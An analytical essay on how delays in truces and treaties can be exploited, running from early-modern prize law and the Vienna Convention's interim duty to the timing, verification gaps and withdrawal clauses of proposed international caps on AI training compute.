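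A government that gains from sinking its rival's ships therefore has more reason to send the news slowly under Vattel's rule than under Grotius's. Vattel limits this advantage by excusing only a sovereign who could not have told its subjects sooner. He also makes captains pay for damage if their ignorance was their own fault. An officer who refused to listen to news of peace, as a British official implied the *Peacock*'s crew did in 1815, could not plead ignorance.

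Grotius allows a party to raise new forces and repair its walls during a truce unless the terms forbid this. Vattel agrees that a ruler may do at home whatever he could do in peacetime, but says he may not use the truce to do safely what enemy fire would have prevented. So the governor of a besieged town may not repair a breach that the besiegers' guns had covered.

By this standard, Arden could recruit gunners in its own capital during a truce. Bringing guns into the disputed valley would be harder to defend if Brey's artillery had previously closed the road. Vattel's rule makes some build-ups a breach even if no clause mentions them. But it applies only during a truce, so it does not stop a party from improving its position before the agreed hour.

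### Captains who knew of the peace before the deadline

Some treaties, such as the Treaty of Ghent, set a separate deadline for captures at sea in each region. A captain who heard of the peace before his region's deadline could keep taking ships that he would otherwise have had to return. The American jurist James Kent discussed this problem in his lecture *Of Truces, Passports, and Treaties of Peace*, first published in 1826.

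Captures after the deadline were simpler. In *Bain v. Speedwell* (1784), the American Federal Court of Appeals considered a schooner taken from the British after the preliminary articles of peace had taken effect. The judges overturned the ruling that the ship was a lawful prize. In their one-sentence explanation, they cited the timing of the capture and did not mention what the captors knew.

In 1783, after hostilities had ceased but before either side knew it, British warships took and destroyed the American ship *Mentor* off Delaware Bay. The owner sued the man who had destroyed the ship and lost. In 1799 he sued the British admiral in command, who had been thirty leagues away and knew nothing of the incident. Sir William Scott, the judge of the High Court of Admiralty, rejected that claim too, because the owner could not hold the admiral liable in place of the person who had done the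 damage.

Scott suggested that such an officer might have to pay compensation despite his ignorance, and that the officer's government should cover the cost. This would have brought the law closer to Grotius than to Vattel. But it didn't help the *Mentor*'s owner, who had already lost his case against that officer. Kent could reconcile the two outcomes only by supposing that prize courts had wide discretion over compensation.

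The case of the British ship *Swineherd* raised the question of early knowledge. The preliminary peace between Britain and France in 1801 allowed five months for hostilities to end in the Indian seas. Within that period, the *Swineherd* left Calcutta for England, carrying a copy of the king's proclamation of the peace and only enough gunpowder for signals. The French privateer *Bellone* captured her, although its captain had heard of the peace from three other ships and saw the proclamation himself.

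A French court at Mauritius nevertheless declared the *Swineherd* a lawful prize, and the Council of Prizes in Paris upheld the decision in 1803. The council reasoned that the five months had not expired and that a British proclamation, without French confirmation, was not sufficient proof of peace.

Several writers on maritime law supported the opposite rule. Balthazard-Marie Emerigon, a French authority on marine insurance, reasoned that a capture after the deadline was void because the law presumed that the captain knew of the peace, so actual knowledge before the deadline should have at least the same effect. Kent preferred this view and cited René-Josué Valin and Domenico Azuni alongside Emerigon. Philippe-Antoine Merlin, who reprinted the arguments from the case in his legal encyclopaedia, declined to give an opinion.

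Emerigon's reasoning is persuasive if the deadline exists only to allow time for news to travel. But the French council had a practical concern that a captain who had to believe his enemy's account of a peace could be tricked by a forged newspaper into letting an enemy ship go. A compromise would let him seize the ship but require its return if the news proved true. That would remove the profit from exploiting early knowledge without forcing him to trust an enemy.

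Charles Stewart might have kept the *Cyane* even under Emerigon's rule. He had heard that the treaty had been signed at Ghent but not that it had been ratified, so he did not know it had taken effect.

A deadline could also protect a captor. Kent describes a British ship that an American privateer lawfully captured before the Ghent deadline and a British warship recaptured after it. Neither captor knew of the peace. In April 1815, a British court at Halifax ruled against the recapture because the privateer's possession had been lawful when the peace took effect. Whoever held a lawfully captured ship at the deadline could keep it, so captains had a reason to capture ships before then.

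### Notifying an armistice

Article 38 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, the treaty rules for land warfare, requires official notice of an armistice to reach the competent authorities and the troops "in good time". Hostilities must stop immediately after the notification or on the date fixed.

Under Article 38, the parties must choose whether the armistice takes effect on notification or on a common date. The article doesn't define "in good time" or forbid attacks before the agreed hour. On 11 November 1918, commanders who knew that the armistice would begin at 11 a.m. could attack at 10 a.m. without violating it. Because notice must be official, a commander also need not treat an enemy's message as an order from his own government, which leaves room for the argument that succeeded in the *Swineherd* case.

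The Regulations also follow Vattel in distinguishing governments from individuals. If private persons break an armistice on their own initiative, Article 41 entitles the injured side to demand their punishment and, where appropriate, compensation. If the other party itself commits a serious violation, Article 40 entitles the injured side to renounce the armistice and, in an emergency, to resume fighting at once.

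### When a treaty begins to bind a state

The general rule, in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is that a treaty enters into force in the way and on the date that its text provides or the negotiating states agree. If neither settles the matter, the treaty enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. Clauses that are needed before then, such as those on how to ratify, apply from the time the states adopt the text.

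Article 25 lets states apply a treaty provisionally, in whole or in part, if the treaty provides for it or the states agree to it in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

Under Article 28, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to an act that took place, or a situation that ended, before the treaty entered into force for that state, unless the parties intended otherwise. Kent wrote that under the older law of peace treaties, ratification related back to signature, so the peace bound both governments from the day they signed. Under the modern rule, the parties have to write such backdating into their agreement.

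Article 78 determines when a formal notification counts as made and when it counts as received. Many treaties have a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the official documents and informs the parties. Suppose Arden sends a notice to the depositary, which receives it on day 20 and tells Brey on day 27. Unless the treaty or another Vienna rule provides otherwise, the notification counts as made on day 20, but Brey counts as having received it only on day 27. When a state ratifies a treaty, however, it normally establishes its consent by depositing the document, whether or not the other states have heard.

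These rules govern communication between states. Unlike the Hague Regulations, the Vienna Convention sets no general deadline for a government to inform the people who must comply. An AI treaty could therefore bind a government on the day it enters into force, even if that government's laboratories have not received instructions.

### The duty not to defeat a treaty before it begins

Article 18, which Kritsiotis quotes in full in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, is the main restraint on a government before a treaty enters into force. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. If the state has already consented to be bound, the duty lasts until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not "unduly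 delayed".

The duty starts no earlier than signature. A draft by the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the convention, would also have covered the negotiations, but governments removed that provision at the Vienna conference in 1968. Article 18 therefore does not cover a rush that begins when ministers announce their plans.

In some agreements, the Article 18 duty also ends before the limits apply. The article's heading in the official British text (FCDO, 1980) describes a duty that applies to a treaty "prior to its entry into force". If a treaty enters into force in January but its cap applies only from July, Article 18 does not cover the months in between. The ordinary duty to perform a treaty in good faith applies instead, but it is hard to invoke against conduct that the timetable seems to permit.

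The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar period in *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997). EU directives give member states time to change their laws. The court held that states need not make the required changes before the deadline, but until then they must not adopt measures liable to seriously compromise the result the directive requires. The ruling concerns EU law and doesn't bind other states, but it shows how a court can preserve a transition period without letting governments use it to defeat the rule.

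*The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* (Gragl and Fitzmaurice, 2019) observes that states have recognised an interim duty, but that Article 18 does not define when a state breaches it. The consequences of a breach are also unclear. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it, while China is a party. In a treaty between the two, the interim duty would therefore have to rest on customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

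### How tribunals have applied the duty

The idea is older than the Vienna Convention. In *Megalidis v. Turkey* (1928), a tribunal of Greek, Turkish and neutral arbitrators ruled that Turkish authorities had acted unlawfully when they seized valuables from a Greek citizen's bank safe after the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne was signed but before it entered into force. The tribunal held that signature already obliged the parties not to do anything that would reduce the importance of the treaty's provisions.

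*Megalidis* set a low threshold for a breach, since taking one person's valuables could hardly have made the whole treaty pointless. In an earlier case, the judges were more lenient toward the state that had acted. On 24 December 1919, seventeen days before the Treaty of Versailles entered into force, Germany transferred a state-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, to a private company. The treaty would give Poland any German state property in the parts of Upper Silesia that Poland received, so the transfer could have deprived Poland of the factory.

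The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Germany in 1926. It said that Germany kept the right to dispose of its property until sovereignty passed, that only a misuse of this right could breach the treaty, and that Poland would have to prove misuse. The timing of the transfer looked suspicious, but that was not enough to prove misuse. The court found that the transfer was within the normal administration of public property and was not designed to gain an unlawful advantage.

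European courts have been more willing to protect those who rely on an agreement. In December 1993 the European Community withdrew a tariff concession on gearboxes from an Austrian factory, a week after approving an agreement that would prohibit the resulting duty from 1 January. The Court of First Instance annulled the measure in *Opel Austria v. Council* (1997), citing good faith and the company's legitimate expectations. The company's case was stronger than if the Community had only signed the agreement, because the Community had already consented to it and the starting date was known.

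In *Greece v. Commission* (2007), the same court considered a joint embassy project in Nigeria. Greece signed a supplementary agreement and took part in the project, but withdrew without ratifying. The European Commission could still recover a share of the costs. Here, too, the result depended on more than a signature, since Greece's conduct had led its partners to expect it to pay.

### Signing a compute cap and training the next day

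Suppose Arden and Brey sign a treaty on day 0 that bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It enters into force once both ratify it, on day 180. On day 1, Arden starts a run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the cap and about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. With 300,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the run takes about 98 days and ends long before the cap applies.

Brey can argue that Arden has defeated the treaty's purpose. If that purpose is to keep models above a certain scale from existing, a single run defeats it, and Arden will still have the weights after day 180. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers gave some support for treating one act this way when they declared that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That treaty has never entered into force, and two of the five, the United States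 and China, had signed it without ratifying it.

Arden can reply that the treaty can still achieve its purpose, because both states can obey the cap from day 180 and every later run will be subject to it. If signature prohibited everything the treaty prohibits, ratification would add very little, and states would have no need for provisional application. Arden could also point out that the two governments chose to wait for ratification when they could have agreed to a standstill. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty supports this argument somewhat, because it postponed its limit for almost 21 months, which implied that large tests could continue until then.

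The result may depend on how the treaty treats models that already exist. If it expressly grandfathers every model trained before day 180, Arden can argue that the parties accepted this risk. If it requires states to delete any model above the cap, Arden can still comply by deleting the new model, although it would keep what its engineers had learned. Brey's argument is probably strongest if the text does neither and its other provisions show that the parties wanted to prevent models of this size. It is also strong if later limits depend on a state's largest existing model, because the training run would then raise Arden's limit.

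The two sides would also dispute whether Arden's motive matters. Article 18 refers to acts that "would defeat" a treaty, which suggests a court should look only at their effect. The drafting history supports this reading, since the International Law Commission changed "calculated to frustrate" in 1962 to "tending to frustrate" in its later draft. On this view, a run that Arden scheduled a year before the negotiations is as much a breach as one it started to beat the deadline.

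But looking only at effects can make the duty very weak, because one state's act seldom makes a treaty impossible to perform, especially a treaty with many parties. The legal scholar Jan Klabbers therefore argued in 2001 for a test of manifest intent, based on whether the conduct itself looks like an attempt to undermine the treaty. Under this test, Brey would not need a memo in which a minister admitted the plan. The 1926 ruling on Chorzów also made purpose relevant, but put the burden of proof on the state alleging misuse.

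Starting the day after signature is weaker evidence against Arden than it seems, because a run of this size requires months of work on data and chips, so Arden must have begun preparing before it signed. Stronger evidence against it would be that it moved the start forward, cancelled other work to free chips or cut short its usual tests. A schedule unchanged from the previous year would favour Arden if intent matters, but would be irrelevant if only effects matter.

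Brey's case would also be harder to make if a private company conducted the run. Article 18 requires the state to refrain from certain acts, but it does not clearly require a government to stop a company from doing something that domestic law still allows. Brey would have a better case if Arden had ordered or directed the run, or supplied the computers. Vattel treated a subject's breach of a truce as the sovereign's own if the sovereign refused to do justice, but he assumed that the truce already bound the subject.

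If Arden had only 100,000 chips, the run would take about 293 days and would still be under way on day 180. Article 28 protects acts that ended before entry into force, so it would not allow Arden to continue. But by day 180 the run would have used about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, six times the cap. Arden could keep the partly trained model unless the treaty required deletion.

Even if Arden breached Article 18, Brey might not get an effective remedy. An international court could hear the dispute only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction, and it might not rule until the model was obsolete. Brey could refuse to ratify, which it was free to do anyway, but then it would lose the cap on Arden's later runs.

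### Ending the duty

A state that has signed but not ratified can end the duty by making clear that it will not become a party. The United States did this in May 2002 with a short letter to the UN secretary-general about the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty it had signed in 2000. Article 18 requires no waiting period or reason, so it gives little protection against a government willing to abandon the treaty openly. But a government that wants its rival to ratify cannot end the duty this way without losing the agreement.

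States have also withdrawn after consenting to be bound by a treaty but before it entered into force for them. Gragl and Fitzmaurice cite Malaysia, which in 2019 withdrew its consent to the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court about a month before the treaty would have bound it.

Provisional application can create larger obligations, and a state can be held liable for breaching them even after it ends. In 1994, Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. It applied the treaty provisionally until 2009, when it announced that it would not become a party. In 2014, arbitrators ordered it to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, because provisional application had bound Russia when it acted against the company. Article 18 alone would not have given the shareholders the treaty's full protection.

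### Declarations that are not treaties

The interim duty in Article 18 does not apply to a declaration that states did not intend to be legally binding. The Vienna Convention covers written agreements between states that are "governed by international law", and a political declaration creates no treaty obligations that could later enter into force. The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed in 2023, is one example. A government that announced a voluntary pause in the same form could start a large training run the next day without breaching Article 18, although other governments might regard it as acting in bad faith.

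A document's title does not settle whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were an international agreement, even though Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never intended to conclude one. A government can also bind itself through its own public statements. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the court found that French officials' statements about ending atmospheric tests had created a legal obligation because they showed an intention to be bound. A head of government who publicly promised to stop large training runs could create an obligation in the same way, but only if the words and circumstances showed that intention.

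## The delays built into proposed AI agreements

The United States and China have no treaty like the one Arden and Brey signed. By late November 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but not to limit what either side trains. We therefore have to look at proposals to see how a limit might be timed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most useful of these because it sets dates for several of its duties.

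### Talks between the United States and China

Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and both governments published short accounts of what he and President Trump had agreed about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which describe a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council expected it "in November 2026". According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already led the first session in the United States that month.

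The channel still needed most of its rules. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Even a telephone line between two capitals therefore takes some time to prepare.

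Negotiators left these details for November because they ran short of time in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary lists questions the two sides could take up, including what counts as a serious risk, how quickly a government must report an incident and what happens if it does not.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he applied this to "any military decisions" and, in the same sentence, to the much narrower category of "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written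 statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding therefore has no clear effective date, and its verification gap has no planned end.

On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. The announcement does not start an interval in the sense used here, because there are no terms yet. It also gives developers little idea of which work to rush. They would benefit from finishing a large training run early if the guardrails capped training compute, but not if they set rules for testing models before release.

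The dialogue was separate from the summit. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column published three days before that date, still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the session took place as planned or what it produced. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent had said earlier in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If so, even a successful session would not have addressed training compute.

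Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the same newspaper that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. They could be wrong, especially if there is a serious accident, but their doubts are a reason to read the draft treaty as a proposal rather than a forecast.

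### The timing clauses of a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, but they drafted its articles so that governments would have something ready if that changed. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join over time, and both would sit on an executive council with power over the agreement. The following clauses set the agreement's timing.

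| Subject | What the draft requires | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | None above 10^24 FLOP, and approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 | From entry into force |
| Existing groups of chips | Registration and consolidation in monitored facilities | Within 120 days of entry into force |
| Models trained earlier | Owners may keep them but may add no more than 10^23 FLOP of training | From entry into force |
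| Chip transfers | Notice to the monitoring body | 14 days |
| Withdrawal | Notice to the other parties | 12 months |

The cap on training applies immediately, but inspectors cannot monitor all the chips until the parties have registered them and brought them together. This leaves a verification gap of up to 120 days, even if every party meets the deadline.

The 120-day delay allows time to find the world's AI chips and move many of them into monitored facilities, and it is not long for work on that scale. Nobody has a complete list of the chips, so Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, short-notice inspections and information from whistleblowers to find them. Owners with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would then have to move them into monitored facilities. This limit is low enough to affect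 many universities and ordinary companies as well as the large laboratories, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Closing the verification gap could also take longer than 120 days. Inspectors would still have to check what registered chips were doing. The treaty allows much computing to continue, including the use of existing models, known as inference, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from the training of a new model. Scher and colleagues want to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips for this purpose. Until those exist, inspectors would need continuous physical access, and the coalition would have to recruit, train and admit them. If some facilities were still waiting for inspectors on day 121, the gap would continue even though the owners had met their deadline.

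The 14-day rule for transfers instead delays the owner of the chips, which gives the monitoring body time to arrange to watch them leave and arrive. A party gains from the two-week wait only if the chips can do unmonitored work during it. That is mainly a concern in the first 120 days, when many chips would be moving at once and some would not yet be on any list.

The draft would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research cannot be counted as chips can, so the coalition would rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. A team that worked out a better training method the week before the agreement took effect would keep what it had learned. The same work a week later would break the agreement, but an interviewer would struggle to establish when it was done.

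### What a data centre could train in 120 days

How much the verification gap matters depends on how much computing fits inside it. Take a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second, and suppose that training achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Together the chips perform

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At this rate they reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Over the full 120 days (10.4 million seconds), they perform about 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 410 times the cap. The table gives the results for other numbers of chips on the same assumptions.

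| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Total after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 244 | 120 days | 10^24 FLOP |
| 10,000 | About 3 days | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100,000 | About 7 hours | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000,000 | About 42 minutes | 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

About 244 chips could complete one prohibited run before the registration deadline, and they would cost around $7.6 million at the price Scher and colleagues give for sixteen H100s. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be well behind the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used roughly four times as much compute. The danger to the agreement comes from the much smaller number of organisations with tens of thousands of chips, and other governments already know where many of their data centres are.

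Knowing where a data centre is does not establish what it is being used for. Its electricity use would show that the chips were busy, but the owner could say that the data centre was running an existing model to answer customers' questions, which the treaty permits. Satellite images probably could not contradict that claim, though a whistleblower might.

The gain also depends on the model the party already has. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so 100,000 chips would not quite match it in 120 days. A laboratory that already had a model of that scale would gain something from better data and methods, but it would need several hundred thousand chips to reach a new scale. A laboratory further behind could gain more from the same 120 days if it had the chips.

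The United States has been trying to keep China from getting advanced chips. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to them, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders for it were few. The same deadline can therefore allow the two countries very different amounts of training.

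### The same run before entry into force

Training above the cap during those 120 days would be a breach, even if nobody could detect it at the time. If the developer instead finished the same run the day before the treaty entered into force, the draft's cap would not yet apply, and the developer would be allowed to keep the model afterwards. The government might still be responsible for the run under the interim duty in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, but how that duty would apply here is disputed.

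This gives developers a strong reason to finish training runs before the treaty enters into force. A run that needs 120 days on 100,000 chips and starts 90 days before that date would be three-quarters complete when the treaty took effect, and would still need about 10^26 FLOP. The allowance for further training of an existing model is 10^23 FLOP, which those chips would use up in 42 minutes. The developer would be left with an unfinished model that it could barely improve. The run would have finished in time if it had started 30 days earlier or used a third more chips.

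The low cap adds to the reward for finishing a large model before the agreement enters into force. Under most arms limits, what a party may build later is not hugely different from what it already has. Scher and colleagues would cap new models' training compute below that of many existing models, so the last large model finished before entry into force could remain among the strongest available for years. They expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at 10^24 FLOP more capable, which would narrow the gap over time. However, their research restrictions are meant to slow that improvement, so the better those restrictions work, the longer the old models would keep their lead.

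The two runs would also be hard to tell apart afterwards. An inspector who finds a large model on day 120 needs to know whether the developer finished it before the treaty began, which is allowed, or two months after. The inspector cannot tell from the weights alone. The developer's records might show the date, but the developer has every reason to present records that give the earlier one. Grandfathering thus lets a party that cheats during the verification gap claim that its model predates the treaty.

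The period before entry into force could easily be longer than the 120-day registration period that follows it, because ratification takes time. If the United States and China signed the treaty and needed a year to bring it into force, 100,000 chips running throughout would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. In the United States, a formal treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and a difficult vote could add more than 120 days. The governments could save some of that time by using a form of agreement that each president could accept alone, although a later president could probably abandon it more easily too.

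### Six stages and countries that join late

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the full agreement in one step, and they also describe a six-stage path to it from present conditions. There is a good case for staging, since governments could practise finding chips and inspecting data centres before much depended on the results. However, developers could read what the last stage would require as soon as governments announced the first.

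If each stage lasted six months, to take an invented figure, the whole path would take three years. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued, quarterly sales measured in computing power would be about sixteen times as large at the end of the path as at the start. Inspectors would have more experience by then, but also far more chips to find, unless an early stage limited production or at least recorded every new chip. The order of the stages therefore matters at least as much as their number. Scher and colleagues would track new chips from the factory, which is easier than looking for old ones because only a few companies make them.

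Scher and colleagues would also let governments revise the thresholds during the negotiations and after the agreement takes effect. This is sensible, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and algorithms keep improving, but it makes the final stage less certain. A developer has a reason to train at 10^26 while it can if it expects the cap to fall from there to 10^24, and it can wait if it expects the cap to rise.

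Each country that joined late would create another delay, because it would have its own date of entry into force and, unless the coalition decided otherwise, its own 120 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor did. These are rough estimates from 2025, and the gaps between countries may have changed. By these estimates, a third country that took a year to join would probably not overtake the founders, but it could still attract companies that wanted somewhere to finish a large training run, along with the chips they needed.

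### Proposals that put the delay elsewhere

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes the Compute Pause Button, which would rely partly on FLOP caps built into the hardware. If nobody can defeat the mechanism, a chip that has it cannot take part in a prohibited run, so the verification gap for that chip closes on the day it is switched on, without an on-site inspector. The delay comes from chips already in use, which do not have the mechanism and may in some cases be impossible to modify.

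If the total computing power in use keeps growing 2.5 times a year, and every new chip from some date onwards has the cap built in, older chips without it would still make up roughly 40 per cent of the total after one year and 16 per cent after two. Except for losses from breakdowns, those chips could train just as large a model after two years as on the first day. A hardware cap would therefore still need something like Scher and colleagues' search for existing chips, at least until the old ones wore out or became too slow to matter.

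If governments strictly applied the audit rule in *Agreements Have a Clock* from the first day, an unaudited cluster would have to stop training until inspectors arrived. Slow inspections would then delay the owner instead of giving it an unwatched period. The remaining problem would be undeclared clusters, since the chips a party hides in the first months are the ones it would use for a breakout years later.

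### Notice of withdrawal

The withdrawal clause creates the same problem in reverse. A party that has given notice to leave is still bound, but it knows when it will be free. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, that is 12 months after notice.

Adding six months to the notice period for withdrawal keeps the cap and the inspectors in place for six months longer, whereas adding six months before entry into force gives a party that much more time to train large models. The longer notice period also gives the other parties more time to change the departing government's mind or prepare for its departure. Scher and colleagues' enforcement outline includes disrupting the development of superintelligence if necessary, so a country that left might face more than diplomatic pressure.

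The departing country can prepare too. It could collect training data, secure electricity and plan its first run, provided the agreement did not restrict these activities themselves. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Its withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Two days later, builders broke ground on interceptor silos in Alaska, so planning had evidently begun before the withdrawal took effect.

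Under an AI treaty, the first prohibited run could follow withdrawal even faster. 100,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP within seven hours of the notice period ending. Those chips would need roughly another five months to train a model at the scale of Grok 4, so the other parties would have about seventeen months between the notice and the finished model. With a million chips, they would have a little over twelve months. Consolidation might even help the departing country, because its chips would already be in large facilities. If those facilities were on its own territory, it would keep the chips after the inspectors left.

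The other parties would have to decide quickly whether to give notice themselves. If Brey gives notice on day 0 and Arden waits until day 10, Arden remains bound for ten days after Brey is free. In ten days 100,000 chips perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 34 times the cap. Arden could avoid this by giving notice on the same day, but then the agreement would be ending for both, even if Brey had only threatened to leave to get better terms. Once both have given notice, everyone knows the last day of cooperation. Fearon's unravelling argument is strongest under that condition, though he doubts that it is strong even then.

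A government may also refuse to wait out a notice period. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and, citing Russian violations, suspended its own obligations at the same time. It left on 2 August and sixteen days later tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a previously banned range. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained.

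## Whether the lesson of old truces applies to AI

The draft treaty has delays in many of the same places as older agreements, but a delay does harm only if someone has good reason to exploit it. The argument that AI developers or their governments would do so needs five premises:

1. An AI agreement will have an interval.
2. A party can make useful progress during the interval.
3. That progress will survive the effective date.
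4. Rivals cannot answer it in time.
5. The gain exceeds the damage to the agreement.

These are roughly the conditions under which Arden's convoys were worthwhile. All of them arguably held in 1641 for the Dutch West India Company, which took Luanda before the truce reached Africa and kept it for seven years. With AI, there is a serious objection to each condition, and a party has no good reason to hurry if even one of them fails.

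### Instant news

In 1609 negotiators allowed a year for word of a truce to reach Asia. Engineers at a laboratory in California or Hangzhou would hear of an AI agreement within minutes and could stop a training run almost as quickly, since they would have no ships to scrap or recall. Two governments could therefore make a cap binding as soon as they announced it, which would leave no period of permitted training to exploit.

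Slow news was never the only cause of delay. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew the terms of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests the day they signed it, but it did not take effect until almost 21 months later. An AI cap might also have to wait for new laws. If it took effect at once, the only gap left would be in verification, and it would last until inspectors had found the chips.

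Instant news also changes who can exploit the interval. Admiral Jol could not plan around the terms of the 1641 truce because he left Recife before it existed. Every AI developer would know the deadline from the first day and have time to prepare for it. Few could break the agreement unknowingly, and neither side would have to stop while the other continued because it had not heard the news. The limits on weapons and fishing that had set dates are therefore a better guide to AI than truces announced by ship.

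### Finding extra computing power

Companies that are already racing each other have little reason to leave chips idle. If they use nearly all their computing power before anyone announces an agreement, the announcement can't make them train much faster.

However, a developer also uses its chips to serve customers, and it can move some of them to training. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan assumes that a leading laboratory at full speed puts half of its compute into making models more capable and 5 per cent into safety research, which leaves 45 per cent for customers. Moving the customers' share to capability research would give that research 1.9 times as much compute. Gan also assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so the laboratory would advance about 38 per cent faster and gain roughly six extra weeks of progress in 120 days. A single training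 run would speed up more, finishing in about 63 days instead of the 120 it would need on the research chips alone.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Gan assumed the division of compute rather than measuring it, and chips that serve customers may lack the fast connections that a large training run needs. A company that cut off its customers for four months would also lose revenue and might lose the customers. It would more likely restrict free users, postpone small experiments and shorten its safety tests. Those steps would free less compute, but might still free enough to finish a run before the deadline.

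Data centres that companies began earlier will still open during the 120-day interval, although nobody can plan and build a large one in that time. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, in which case a country would gain nearly 60 per cent in 120 days without ordering any chips in response to the agreement. Epoch AI's lower growth figure for chip sales, a factor of 2.5 a year, implies a gain of about 35 per cent. If ratification took a year, companies could also buy more chips and fit them into existing buildings. How quickly they could do so depends on what suppliers have ready to sell, and export controls provide some evidence on this.

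### Buying before export controls

The United States and its allies restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the parts and machines needed to make them. Buyers could often see a new restriction coming and stocked up before it took effect.

One such restriction covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply an AI processor with data. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and some Chinese start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected American controls. Its sources said that purchases had risen since early 2024 and that China provided about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year (Reuters, carried by Daily Sabah, 2024).

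The US Commerce Department's rule took effect on its release, 2 December, but the compliance date for most provisions was 31 December (*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, 2024). AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* relays a report that Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled seven million Samsung HBM chips, probably worth more than $1 billion, in the month before the restrictions came into effect. The buyers used a delay the government had announced if that month was December, or acted on what they expected if it was November.

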